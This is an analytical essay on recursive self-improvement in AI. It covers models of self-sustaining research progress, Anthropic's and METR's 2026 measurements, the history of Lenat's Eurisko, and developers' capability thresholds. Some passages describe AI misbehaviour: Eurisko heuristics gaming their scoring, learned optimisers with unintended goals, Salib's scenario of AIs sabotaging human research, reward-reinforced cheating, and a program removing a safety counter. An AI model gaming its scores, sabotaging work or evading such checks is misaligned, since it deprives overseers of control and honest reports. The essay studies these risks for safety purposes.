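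*R* falls in every scenario because Burtsev gives each research approach a ceiling, and *σ* grows without limit as *x* approaches that ceiling. A new kind of model could raise the ceiling and start another period of growth. He says there are no direct estimates yet of *a*, how fast closure rises, or how fast research gets harder.

### The same boundary in economics

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach almost the same condition from the economics of research and try to quantify it using elasticities. The elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage by which the first changes when the second rises by 1 percent.

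The quantity they follow is algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method needs a third of the computing power to produce an equally good model, efficiency has tripled. More efficient algorithms affect the rate of new discoveries in two ways. They change it directly, because past discoveries make later ones easier or harder. Call this elasticity *s*. They also produce more capable models, with elasticity *c*, and more capable models speed up discovery, with elasticity *d*. Progress accelerates by itself when

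*s* + *c* · *d* > 1.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is new discoveries divided by the existing stock. If the stock rises by 1 percent and discoveries rise by more than 1 percent, the growth rate rises without any extra people or computers, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration. At exactly 1, growth stays exponential.

When *s* is below 1, the condition is equivalent to *c* · *d*/(1 − *s*) > 1. This has the form of Burtsev's reproduction number, with 1 − *s* in place of frontier hardening and *c* · *d* in place of *χa*. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found *s* to be well below 1, so firms need ever more research to keep up the same growth. AI research might differ because AI systems can do some of it.

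The main differences are that Burtsev includes the delay between generations and the spread of improvements between laboratories, while Cunningham and colleagues include revenue. In their model, better AI models earn more money, which buys more chips and data, so progress can accelerate by itself even if the research loop alone is too weak to make it accelerate.

Their estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score from the research organisation Epoch AI. They assume research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year, which makes the return to research equal to 1. They also estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's ECI score by 6.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus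 4.7, so by this estimate Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. With their numbers, *R* in the worked example is about 0.56.

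They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) considered a related figure, an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers produce. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code would make them about 2.8 (√8) times as productive, or less if AI mostly speeds up the less important code. Some of the extra code may also just be wordier. A gain of 2.8 would bring *R* down to about 0.4.

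Other uncertainties push the estimate up. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency each year comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training. A more recent estimate, covering the whole process, is tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops from 15 percent a point to about 7, and the 9 percent exceeds it. The conclusion that feedback is too weak therefore depends on which efficiency estimate is used. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough, which seems fair.

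An acceleration in AI progress might be brief or uneven. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing, the total drops only from 100 to 50, so efficiency at most doubles and the acceleration ends. Limited computing power could also slow progress if new algorithms help only in very large training runs, as some evidence suggests. And because AI is best at tasks with answers that are easy to check, it might speed up coding and mathematics enormously while improving slowly at most other work.

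### A threshold inside the program

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, look for the threshold inside the program. They start from a question the mathematician John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s about how a machine could build a copy of itself. He thought that machines below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. His self-copying machine needed a working part and a tape containing a description of the machine.

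A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can obtain its own complete source code and compute with it. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own text. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself and can choose modifications based on the simulation. They call this ability introspection and propose that it may be necessary for complete and autonomous recursive self-improvement. In their view, current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor their own answers to some extent, but there is no evidence that they have full access to their own workings or full authority to change them.

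This shows mathematically that self-simulating programs can exist, but not that they get better. A program needs more than access to its own code to improve. A quine, which prints its own source code, can be a few lines long and do nothing else. A compiler that translates its own source code has access to all of it but stops gaining after one pass. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement.

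To argue that self-knowledge is necessary, Zhang and colleagues point to systems that stall without it. In one method, a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer, and the gains run out after a few rounds. Models also often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. But these failures could have other causes. Zhang and colleagues themselves mention model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose variety, and note that it would affect even a system with a perfect picture of itself. The hyperagents of 2026 got better at making improvements while their weights stayed frozen, and that result didn't require insight into the weights.

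Zhang and colleagues can reply that such systems aren't fully autonomous because they rely on tests written by people. The claim is then easier to defend but less relevant, because a company doesn't need a fully autonomous system to build better models faster. If we treat the company as the system that improves, it already has the self-description that von Neumann put on a tape, in its models' code, weights and training records. The proposal is a little more than a formal result because it offers an explanation of why present systems stall, but the evidence doesn't yet favor that explanation over others. Researchers could test it directly by giving otherwise similar systems different amounts of access to their own workings and measuring how long each kept improving.

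### What inspecting one program can reveal

If Burtsev or Cunningham and colleagues are right, the threshold is a property of a whole research system of people, models and computers. In the earlier example, *a* was 3, *χ* was 0.5, *σ* was 2 and *R* was 0.75. Suppose the laboratory speeds up its testing, so that more of the AI's ideas reach the next model and *χ* rises to 0.8. *R* becomes 1.2, and gains that used to fade now grow, even though the current model's weights haven't changed.

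The distinction between tools and agents doesn't mark the threshold either. Burtsev points out that closure can be high while people stay closely involved, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently. A tool that only suggests experiments could therefore help a laboratory cross the threshold. A highly autonomous agent could have low closure if its results fail their tests or never make it into a new model. A large speed-up doesn't require full automation, and in May METR (2026) criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports for overlooking this.

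Self-improvement can sustain itself across several laboratories but not within any one of them. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each unit of gain at one brings 0.7 units in the next round at that laboratory and, through published papers and shared software, 0.4 units at the other. Alone, each has an *R* of 0.7 and its gains fade. But if both start with one unit, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round, so together they are past the boundary. Burtsev proves a general version of this for any number of laboratories. An inspector with complete access to only one laboratory could correctly report that it was not self-sustaining and miss that the pair was.

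Inspection can still rule a system out. A spam filter that can only move messages between folders contributes nothing to AI research, so its recursive gain is zero wherever someone installs it. The same goes for a chess engine or a thermostat. But a general coding model's contribution depends on who uses it and for what.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much its model Claude contributes to building later models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which runs from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where AI identifies a problem and develops, tests and deploys a solution without any human involvement. At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at level 4 rose from under 1 percent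 in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, but none was at level 5.

Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of Claude's contribution. Having Claude rate Claude's contribution is an obvious weakness. If Anthropic rated both months the same way, the steep rise between them is more trustworthy than the estimate that Claude led 26 percent of internal AI research and development, because a constant bias would affect both months' figures.

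A larger problem is that the index measures who does the work, while *R* depends on how much the work improves the next model. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be lower, because people still supervise those tasks, or higher, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks.

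In the same month, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing it and setting the priorities. A research intern like this could speed up research considerably, but the claim doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving as a result. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is a model that can advance deep learning research itself.

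Ramez Naam objected that same September, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, that the rate of progress had not kept climbing. By his reading, results on OpenAI's real research tasks were flat. The rate is the right thing to look at, because it has to keep rising if *R* stays above 1. When *R* is below 1, feedback speeds up progress for a while and then the pace levels off.

### METR's findings of November 2026

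The strongest evidence against Naam's objection appeared on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

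The data included models that Anthropic had not released, which matters for Naam's point. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in capability, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading, and reports that adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

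The size of the effect is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on those could be faster than on other work, as Cunningham and colleagues expect. On 17 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

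Employees' impressions of their own productivity are an even less reliable guide. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unassisted. If everyone's research went 12 times as fast, it would be hard to explain why the models were improving only twice as fast, unless something else was slowing progress.

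Even taken at face value, a doubled pace doesn't show that improvement sustains itself. In the worked example, steady human effort and an *R* of 0.5 also double the pace, which then stops rising. The speed-up is close to Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models have crossed that threshold. If Anthropic's pace stayed at 1.9 times its old level, *R* would be about 0.47, or closer to 0.4 after leaving out the fifth of the speed-up that METR attributes to other causes. Cunningham and colleagues' method gives similar values. If the pace is still climbing, *R* is higher and could already be above 1.

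METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's researchers also say that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In Burtsev's terms, this secrecy lowers *R* for the industry as a whole, because one laboratory's gains help others less. Outsiders also lack data they would need to estimate *R*.

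## Whether a system could cross the line by accident

Nobody has more than a rough estimate of how close any laboratory is to self-sustaining improvement, so a system might begin to improve itself recursively without its builders intending or foreseeing it. This possibility is the main reason people give for wanting precautions around systems that still look like tools.

### The argument for acting early

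In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky worries about a "hard takeoff", in which self-improvement sustains itself and quickly carries a system far past human ability. His case for preparing early has four premises:

1. Whether a system can take off depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting itself, not on how safe anyone has made it.
2. The builders cannot locate that point beforehand.
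3. The system can reach the point without anyone intending it.
4. The harm could be impossible to undo.

If all four are true, builders have to put safeguards in place before the system reaches the point, because they may have no chance to add them afterwards. Yudkowsky explicitly makes the claim about computing power and rewriting skill. He never quite says that builders can't locate the point, but his argument depends on it, because builders who could locate it could wait until just before then to add safeguards.

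A program with harmless goals and one with dangerous goals could take off at the same point if they were equally good at rewriting themselves. But precautions around a program can move that point. If people have to review every change before it takes effect, fewer of the system's improvements reach its successor, which lowers the reproduction number. So the first premise holds for the safety of a system's goals, but not for the precautions its builders take.

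Yudkowsky also thought that slow progress would make a takeoff more sudden. The longer people take to build AI, the more computing power it will have, so a less intelligent system could take off. A clumsy design also leaves more room for improvement. Suppose the first version needs a thousand processors to do one researcher's work. If a rewrite cuts that to ten, the same thousand processors can do the work of a hundred researchers.

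The claim about irreversible harm depends on how fast the system's lead grows. Yudkowsky assumed that a superhuman AI with bad goals would probably be a total loss for humanity even if it were in a basement with no internet access and only a text terminal. If a system's lead doubles every few hours, nobody can react in time. If the lead takes years to double, as in the earlier example with a reproduction number of 1.1, people could stop training or restrict access to the weights in that time.

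### What Eurisko did

Yudkowsky's example of a project that took the risk with no safeguards is Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived in 1976. It grew out of an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician). Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, recounts that Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for making discoveries. AM progressed from combining sets to addition and multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme examples, which led to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

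After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, and it started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets weren't much use for numbers. In Eurisko, he stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so the program could apply its heuristics to the heuristics themselves. For example, AM had a rule that if a concept has few examples, it should try a more general version. Eurisko could apply a rule like this to a rarely used heuristic to produce one that would be used more often.

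Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* lists eight areas in which he tried the Eurisko program, including the discovery of heuristics that help it discover heuristics. Eurisko was therefore an early attempt at recursion in the strict sense, where a change alters the process that makes the next change.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat gave it 146 concepts from the game and ran some 10,000 simulated battles. Each concept had a numerical worth that changed with the results. Energy guns started at 500 and eventually dropped to 100, because ships were easy to armor against them. Most human players built about 20 agile, lightly armored ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, and it easily won the 1981 tournament. The organizers changed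 the rules shortly before the 1982 tournament, but some of Eurisko's heuristics were general enough to work under the new rules, and it won again.

Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first win. He left the program running in his office each night and read the results in the morning, encouraging the ideas that looked fruitful and removing mistakes.

### Why Eurisko stalled

AM had worked by making small changes to code in the programming language LISP. A small change to the code for a mathematical function often gives another meaningful function. But when Lenat tried the same changes on heuristics, they "almost always produced useless (often worse than useless) new rules". He had to invent a language that divides each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. In this form, a simple change usually gave a rule that at least meant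 something, and the new language greatly improved Eurisko's ability to improve itself.

He had also let the program edit its own main control loop. According to Lenat, this always caused bugs, partly because the program wasn't good enough at programming. It did better with smaller changes, and Johnson reports that it made some parts of its own code more efficient.

Some of Eurisko's new heuristics exploited its scoring system. Lenat noticed that one heuristic's worth kept rising because it searched for the most highly rated new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. Other heuristics did little except trigger themselves in an endless loop.

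Eurisko also needed a great deal of knowledge from people. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, who edited LessWrong's article on Eurisko, write that each new field required many new concepts and starting heuristics. This led Lenat to begin Cyc, a huge database of common sense. He kept Eurisko's source code private, so for decades outsiders had to rely largely on his account of what the program could do. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how the code turned up in public archives after his death in 2023.

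When Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat was taking "a real (albeit tiny) risk" by switching on Eurisko, he knew that the program had stalled, but he was judging the decision by what people knew beforehand. There had never been a program like it, and nobody had shown that it couldn't take off. If it had taken off, nothing in its design could have guided what happened next. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered the possibility, which he found disturbing.

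He is more convincing about the neglect than about the risk. Lenat had to let the program try before he learned that it broke its own control loop, so that result couldn't have given him confidence on the first day. But almost every new program is the first of its kind in some way, and knowing that nobody has ruled out a disaster doesn't help anyone tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a trillion.

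### Igniting the atmosphere

Yudkowsky compares Eurisko with the Manhattan Project, where physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. A 1946 paper by three of them, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, gave calculations showing that it could not. Yudkowsky argues that a very small chance of destroying the planet was enough to justify that paper, and that nobody wrote a similar one about the risk from Eurisko.

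He writes that the probability before the first test was "allegedly" three in one million, but gives no source. People usually trace the number to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck about her interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been greater than about three in a million. That makes the figure the most risk he would accept, and poor evidence of how likely the physicists thought the disaster was.

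Yudkowsky also compares the intelligence a system needs for takeoff to critical mass. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. At critical mass, each split causes one more on average, which is a reproduction number of 1. Above critical mass, the reaction grows.

Physicists could calculate where these boundaries lay because they could measure the reactions. For the atmosphere, they compared the energy that colliding nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that hot air would lose. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for self-improvement, because the quantities in Burtsev's formula have not been estimated directly. Yudkowsky suggests that something similar to the atmospheric calculations might hold for the period after Eurisko, but the only evidence was that one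 program had not gone into runaway self-improvement.

Even an accurate calculation doesn't prevent accidents. In May 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a reflector slightly away from a plutonium core when the screwdriver slipped and the core went past critical. He knocked the reflector away almost at once, but died of radiation sickness nine days later. Slotin knew what would happen if the reflector closed, but AI researchers know much less about where their systems' threshold is.

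### Slowing down to ask for directions

Yudkowsky advises putting in each structural safeguard one step early, where the steps depend on what the system can do. For example, an AI should treat corrections as information before it can resist them, and be able to represent the possibility that its design is wrong before it understands that design. Non-profit projects could work two or more steps ahead.

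Programmers can test for abilities such as resisting a change, so they don't need to know exactly where takeoff begins. But this approach assumes that the abilities arrive in roughly the expected order. Language models could discuss their own possible design faults long before anyone could trust them to repair one.

His other remedy is a "controlled ascent", in which a system that is improving too fast slows down until its programmers catch up. A simple version needs only a counter. Suppose a program like Eurisko normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, and programmers regularly confirm that they have looked at the latest changes. Yudkowsky suggests responses such as these:

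| Improvements nobody has checked | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Send the programmers an early alert |
| 50,000 | Stop seeking improvements and call the programmers |
| 51,000 | Save everything and shut down |
| 51,050 | Shut down through separate emergency code |

At the normal rate of 1,000 a day, a two-week holiday would add only 14,000, so the programmers could leave the system running. If the rate doubled every day, the total would pass 50,000 on the sixth day. The program should check the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a great deal in an hour. Yudkowsky thought most alarms would come from brief jumps that soon levelled off, but that programmers should be present for those too. He wanted the counter to cover cases like Lenat's habit of leaving Eurisko to run overnight.

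The precaution is easy to add, and he wanted it in every recursively self-improving system, however primitive. He admitted that it counts improvements without measuring their size, and that a program might mistake it for a bug and remove it. A more intelligent system would need a reason, within its own goals, to wait for people. He wrote that he would still be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" during a controlled ascent.

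A counter's failure to account for the size of each improvement matters most for present systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds, so a counter set for thousands of improvements would never have gone off, however large those improvements were. A measure of the pace of progress, such as Anthropic's early-warning threshold, avoids this problem but takes much longer to give a result.

### How it might happen with present systems

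A program that rewrites itself could turn out to be better at improving itself than its designers expected, which is the Eurisko case. The closest present examples are coding agents that edit their own scaffolds. These have produced surprises, such as how much the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved scaffold helped a newer model. A similar jump could happen at a bad time if someone upgraded the model in a system that was already modifying itself. But the published systems run for a limited number of rounds with frozen weights. Such a system is quite likely to improve in unexpected ways, but runaway improvement looks unlikely unless someone also gives it control of training.

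Evan Hubinger and colleagues raised a different possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for weights that score well, and a network might score well by running a search of its own, comparing possible actions and picking the best one for some goal. Training would then have produced a learned optimiser that nobody wrote, perhaps with a goal its developers didn't choose.

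Salib compares this to evolution, which selected people for how well they passed on their genes but left them caring about food and sex for their own sake. He also describes an AI trained in a virtual world to open chests with keys. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had learned a goal slightly different from the intended one, though the result doesn't show that it searches internally.

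Chess provides better evidence of internal search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported signs that, while choosing its current move, Leela Chess Zero's network represents moves it will make later. But a network that looks ahead in chess can't rewrite itself. With fixed weights, a learned optimiser could cause lasting change only through its scaffold or by influencing later training. OpenAI's training reinforced cheating before the July break-in, but there is no sign that this made the model better at improving AI. So far, learned optimisers give more reason to worry about a system's goals than about whether it will start improving itself.

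People could also build the parts of a loop separately without noticing that they form one. Suppose one team at a company writes software that has a model turn its own failures into practice problems. Another team automates training on new problems, and the testing team automates the choice of the best resulting model. Then somebody sets the company's tools to switch to the latest model every Monday. Each week's model now writes the problems that train the next one. The procedure stays the same, so the loop isn't recursive yet. It becomes recursive if an engineer also lets the model tune the training software, which might take a single change to a list of permissions.

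The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July shows how quickly separate parts can become a larger system. But joining parts into a self-improving loop is much easier than making the loop strong enough to sustain itself. If each part contributed as little as AlphaEvolve's 1 percent gain in training speed, the gains would shrink with each round. An accidental loop is most dangerous in a laboratory where each part already contributes a large improvement.

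Finally, people might leave the research process so gradually that nobody notices when they stop controlling it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), a computer scientist and game theorist, describes a working group he joined in October 2026 that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. The group first had to agree on what counted, including whether it would count if AI did all the work and people only approved each step. Conitzer warns that people may no longer understand the steps they approve, and may allow them because the AI argues that they are safe. He doubts that even an experienced judge would often overrule a program that labels a defendant "high-risk", and expects overruling a superhuman AI to be harder still.

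Present systems would most likely cross the line by gradually taking over research from people. This requires no surprising ability, and each step saves time. Anthropic's published R&D Automation Index already shows Claude leading a growing share of the company's research, so the trend is neither hidden nor unforeseen. The accident would be that human approval stops making a difference while everyone still counts it as supervision.

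### Most changes fail, and the rest spread

Eurisko's record suggests that a program which changes itself at random will nearly always break something, but such a program can test its changes and discard the failures. If one change in a hundred helps, the other 99 use time and computing power but needn't do lasting damage. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents partly to prevent such damage. Failures still make an accident less likely, because a program that needs thousands of tests for each gain will improve slowly enough for people to notice. This protection weakens as models get better at programming, since a larger share of their changes will work.

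The economist Robin Hanson made a broader case against takeoff in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He argued that earlier leaps in growth, such as farming and industry, came from many innovations that spread among many people, and that no single farm or factory outgrew the rest of the world. He thought an AI project would also depend on other people's tools and knowledge, and that others would copy or buy its improvements. Yudkowsky replied that economic history has no real precedent for a mind that redesigns itself. He pointed out that fairly modest changes to the brain had separated humans from chimpanzees.

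The 2010 LessWrong discussion *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute) returned to this dispute. One participant thought inventions generally develop much faster after the first working prototype. Another disagreed, arguing that prototypes usually accomplish little, even when the invention helps build its own next generation, as machine tools and computers do. A third recalled Yudkowsky's view that he and Hanson fundamentally disagreed about what counts as good evidence. That disagreement is probably why the debate settled so little.

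Events since then have partly supported Hanson. Several companies build leading models, and they learn from each other's papers and products. But they have also begun to keep their best models and methods to themselves, which makes local growth more likely. Even if Hanson is right, his argument doesn't rule out an accidental crossing. If a whole industry crossed the line together, like the two laboratories in the earlier example, no single company could stop the process by switching off its own systems.

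### The cost of a training run

Training a leading model takes so much money and computing power that it seems impossible to do by accident. A participant in the LessWrong discussion thought many AI researchers weren't worried because they assumed AI would come from something like the Manhattan Project, with plenty of resources for safety. The participant thought it might instead come from a few people in a basement, like the first aeroplane. For leading models, the researchers' assumption has proved more accurate.

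As an ordinary user, Conitzer experimented by asking an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch in its current environment. It did so without further instructions, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several with some success. The resulting model was still poor, because good models require far more computing power than he had. He finds this reassuring about ordinary users, but less so about AI companies, which have better models and far more resources. He also thinks a few key improvements to the algorithms might be enough for an AI to train a model more powerful than itself.

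High costs guarantee that somebody authorises a run, but they don't guarantee that anybody knows what is happening inside it. In July, eight days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Changing a scaffold also costs much less than training a new model. High costs are therefore a good reason to doubt that a hobbyist could secretly train a new model, but a weaker reason to doubt that an accident could happen inside a company that is already paying for the computers.

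### Whether an AI would want a stronger successor

Salib objects that a capable AI would often have reason to avoid improving itself. His example is an AI trained to make paper clips by earning rewards for bending metal into the right shape. It might come to value the bending more than the clips. If it trains a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting clips in a mold is faster, and come to value casting. The first AI would have created a stronger rival for the same metal. Salib argues that the first AI faces the same danger people face when they build AI, and that it can't avoid the danger by copying its reward function, because its learned goal may differ from what that function rewards.

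He expects AIs to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to reliably give a successor their own goals. Deliberate self-improvement seems to require recognising the danger, and most people can understand the danger even though few can improve AI. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time around the human level, at least if AIs can influence it. They might even sabotage human research to prevent stronger rivals.

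This argument is a good reply to the claim that any intelligent agent will obviously want to improve itself, but it is much less useful against accidents. Salib accepts that an AI might improve itself by a fluke, perhaps through outside selection, though he thinks this would be less reliable than deliberate research. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves largely in this way, keeping agents that score well whether or not they could recognise a danger in self-improvement. Salib also sets aside narrow systems that people use to improve AI, because they have no goals of their own to protect. He calls this possibility "a serious danger" in a footnote, but it describes much of what laboratories now do.

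Salib's prediction has little support so far. Current models can explain the risks of more powerful AI, but they help build it when asked. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Salib could reply that these models are below the level he had in mind, or that they have no say in what their developers do with them. Either way, the incentive he describes doesn't yet provide much protection.

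### Whether a bare possibility is enough

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who hoped to build general AI, thought the Singularity Institute had shown that disaster was possible but not that it was likely. He called its position the "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AI without proof of its good intentions will almost certainly destroy humanity. In the LessWrong discussion, he predicted that a formal version of the argument would leave the probability of disaster extremely uncertain and would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency.

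Another participant replied that engineers should design for the worst case even if it is improbable. Someone multiplied a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone by the world's population and got 6.5 million expected deaths. But if the same project also had a 0.2 percent chance of saving everyone, the same arithmetic would make it wrong not to go ahead. One reply was that this doesn't hold if more work could improve the odds first.

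That last reply is the important one because it weighs a precaution against its drawbacks. Suppose a program has a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people, which is an average of 8,000 deaths. An improvements counter that halved the risk would be worth far more than a week of a programmer's time. Stopping all AI research for a year would be much harder to justify at that probability, since it would also delay any medical advances that AI might bring. If the chance were one in a trillion, the average would be 0.008 deaths, and even spending a week on the counter would be questionable.

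The mere possibility that a system could cross the line by accident can justify precautions that take little effort, but only if there is reason to think the probability isn't vanishingly small. In 2001, there was little reason to think so for commercial software, and Yudkowsky did not expect any given commercial system to threaten humanity. There is still no such reason for a spam filter. There is one for agents that do AI research inside a laboratory, because of the evidence of limited recursion and faster progress, though that evidence isn't enough to estimate the probability.

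### Starting it on purpose

Some companies now want recursive self-improvement. One, called Recursive, says on its website that it is building "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Conitzer asks when starting the process would make sense if someone else faces the same choice. In his model, two players can each press a button to begin recursive self-improvement. Pressing it gives a player a benefit of 1, and each process causes expected damage *r* to both players. The table shows one player's payoff.

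| | The other presses | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Don't press | −*r* | 0 |

Pressing changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. If *r* is 1/4, both press and both benefit. If *r* is 3/4, both still press, but each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would get if neither pressed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. If *r* is 3/2, even a purely self-interested player should not press.

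The result changes if the damage doesn't add up, for example because such processes either always end humanity or never do. When both players press, each then gets 1 − *r*. With *r* still at 3/2, a player who expects the other to hold back should hold back too. But a player who expects the other to press will suffer the damage anyway and might as well take the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbors who like candles and share a house that might be extremely flammable. He thinks that if they had always lit tiny candles safely, they could keep lighting candles out of habit when only large, dangerous ones were for sale. AI companies may be in a similar position, since each is used to the others pushing ahead.

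Accidents and deliberate starts therefore call for different precautions. An agreement not to press the button removes the incentive to go first, but it wouldn't stop a company's ordinary research from turning into recursive self-improvement. An improvements counter might catch that, but a company that wants a takeoff can raise the limit. Conitzer admits that in practice there may be no decision as sharp as pressing his button, but he says people could create one by defining a red line. A company that reached the line would then have to decide openly whether to go on.

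## How AI developers set and test capability thresholds

Conitzer's red line would work only if a company could tell when it had reached that line. The largest AI developers have been working on this problem since 2023. Each publishes a framework that lists dangerous abilities its models might acquire and describes how the company will respond. A capability threshold is the level at which an ability requires further safeguards.

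### The parts of a threshold

A threshold has four parts. The developer states an ability, such as doing an entry-level researcher's job, and chooses a test for it. It leaves a margin, so that a model reaches the test's warning level before it has the ability. It also names a safeguard that must be in place by then, such as better protection against theft of the weights.

The margin has proved especially hard to set. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic measured it in effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. It set the margin at a factor of six and tested again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Suppose a model passes at 100 units but would have set off the alarm at 101. The next test comes at 400 units, and the dangerous ability shouldn't appear before 606, so the company still has time to act.

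A fixed margin only works if Anthropic can predict what a model with six times the effective compute will be able to do. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the margin, and that it could not make confident predictions with its techniques. It dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 and now relies on informal estimates.

The abilities that thresholds cover have changed too. Anthropic's autonomy threshold originally concerned a model that could survive and copy itself without help. In 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing and added a threshold for speeding up AI research, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it separated self-improvement from self-copying and from long unsupervised action. Both companies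 had come to see faster AI research as dangerous even if a model never escapes.

### The three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches the upper one, Critical, if it can fully automate AI research and development. The leading indicator of this is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is that OpenAI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains that pace for several months.

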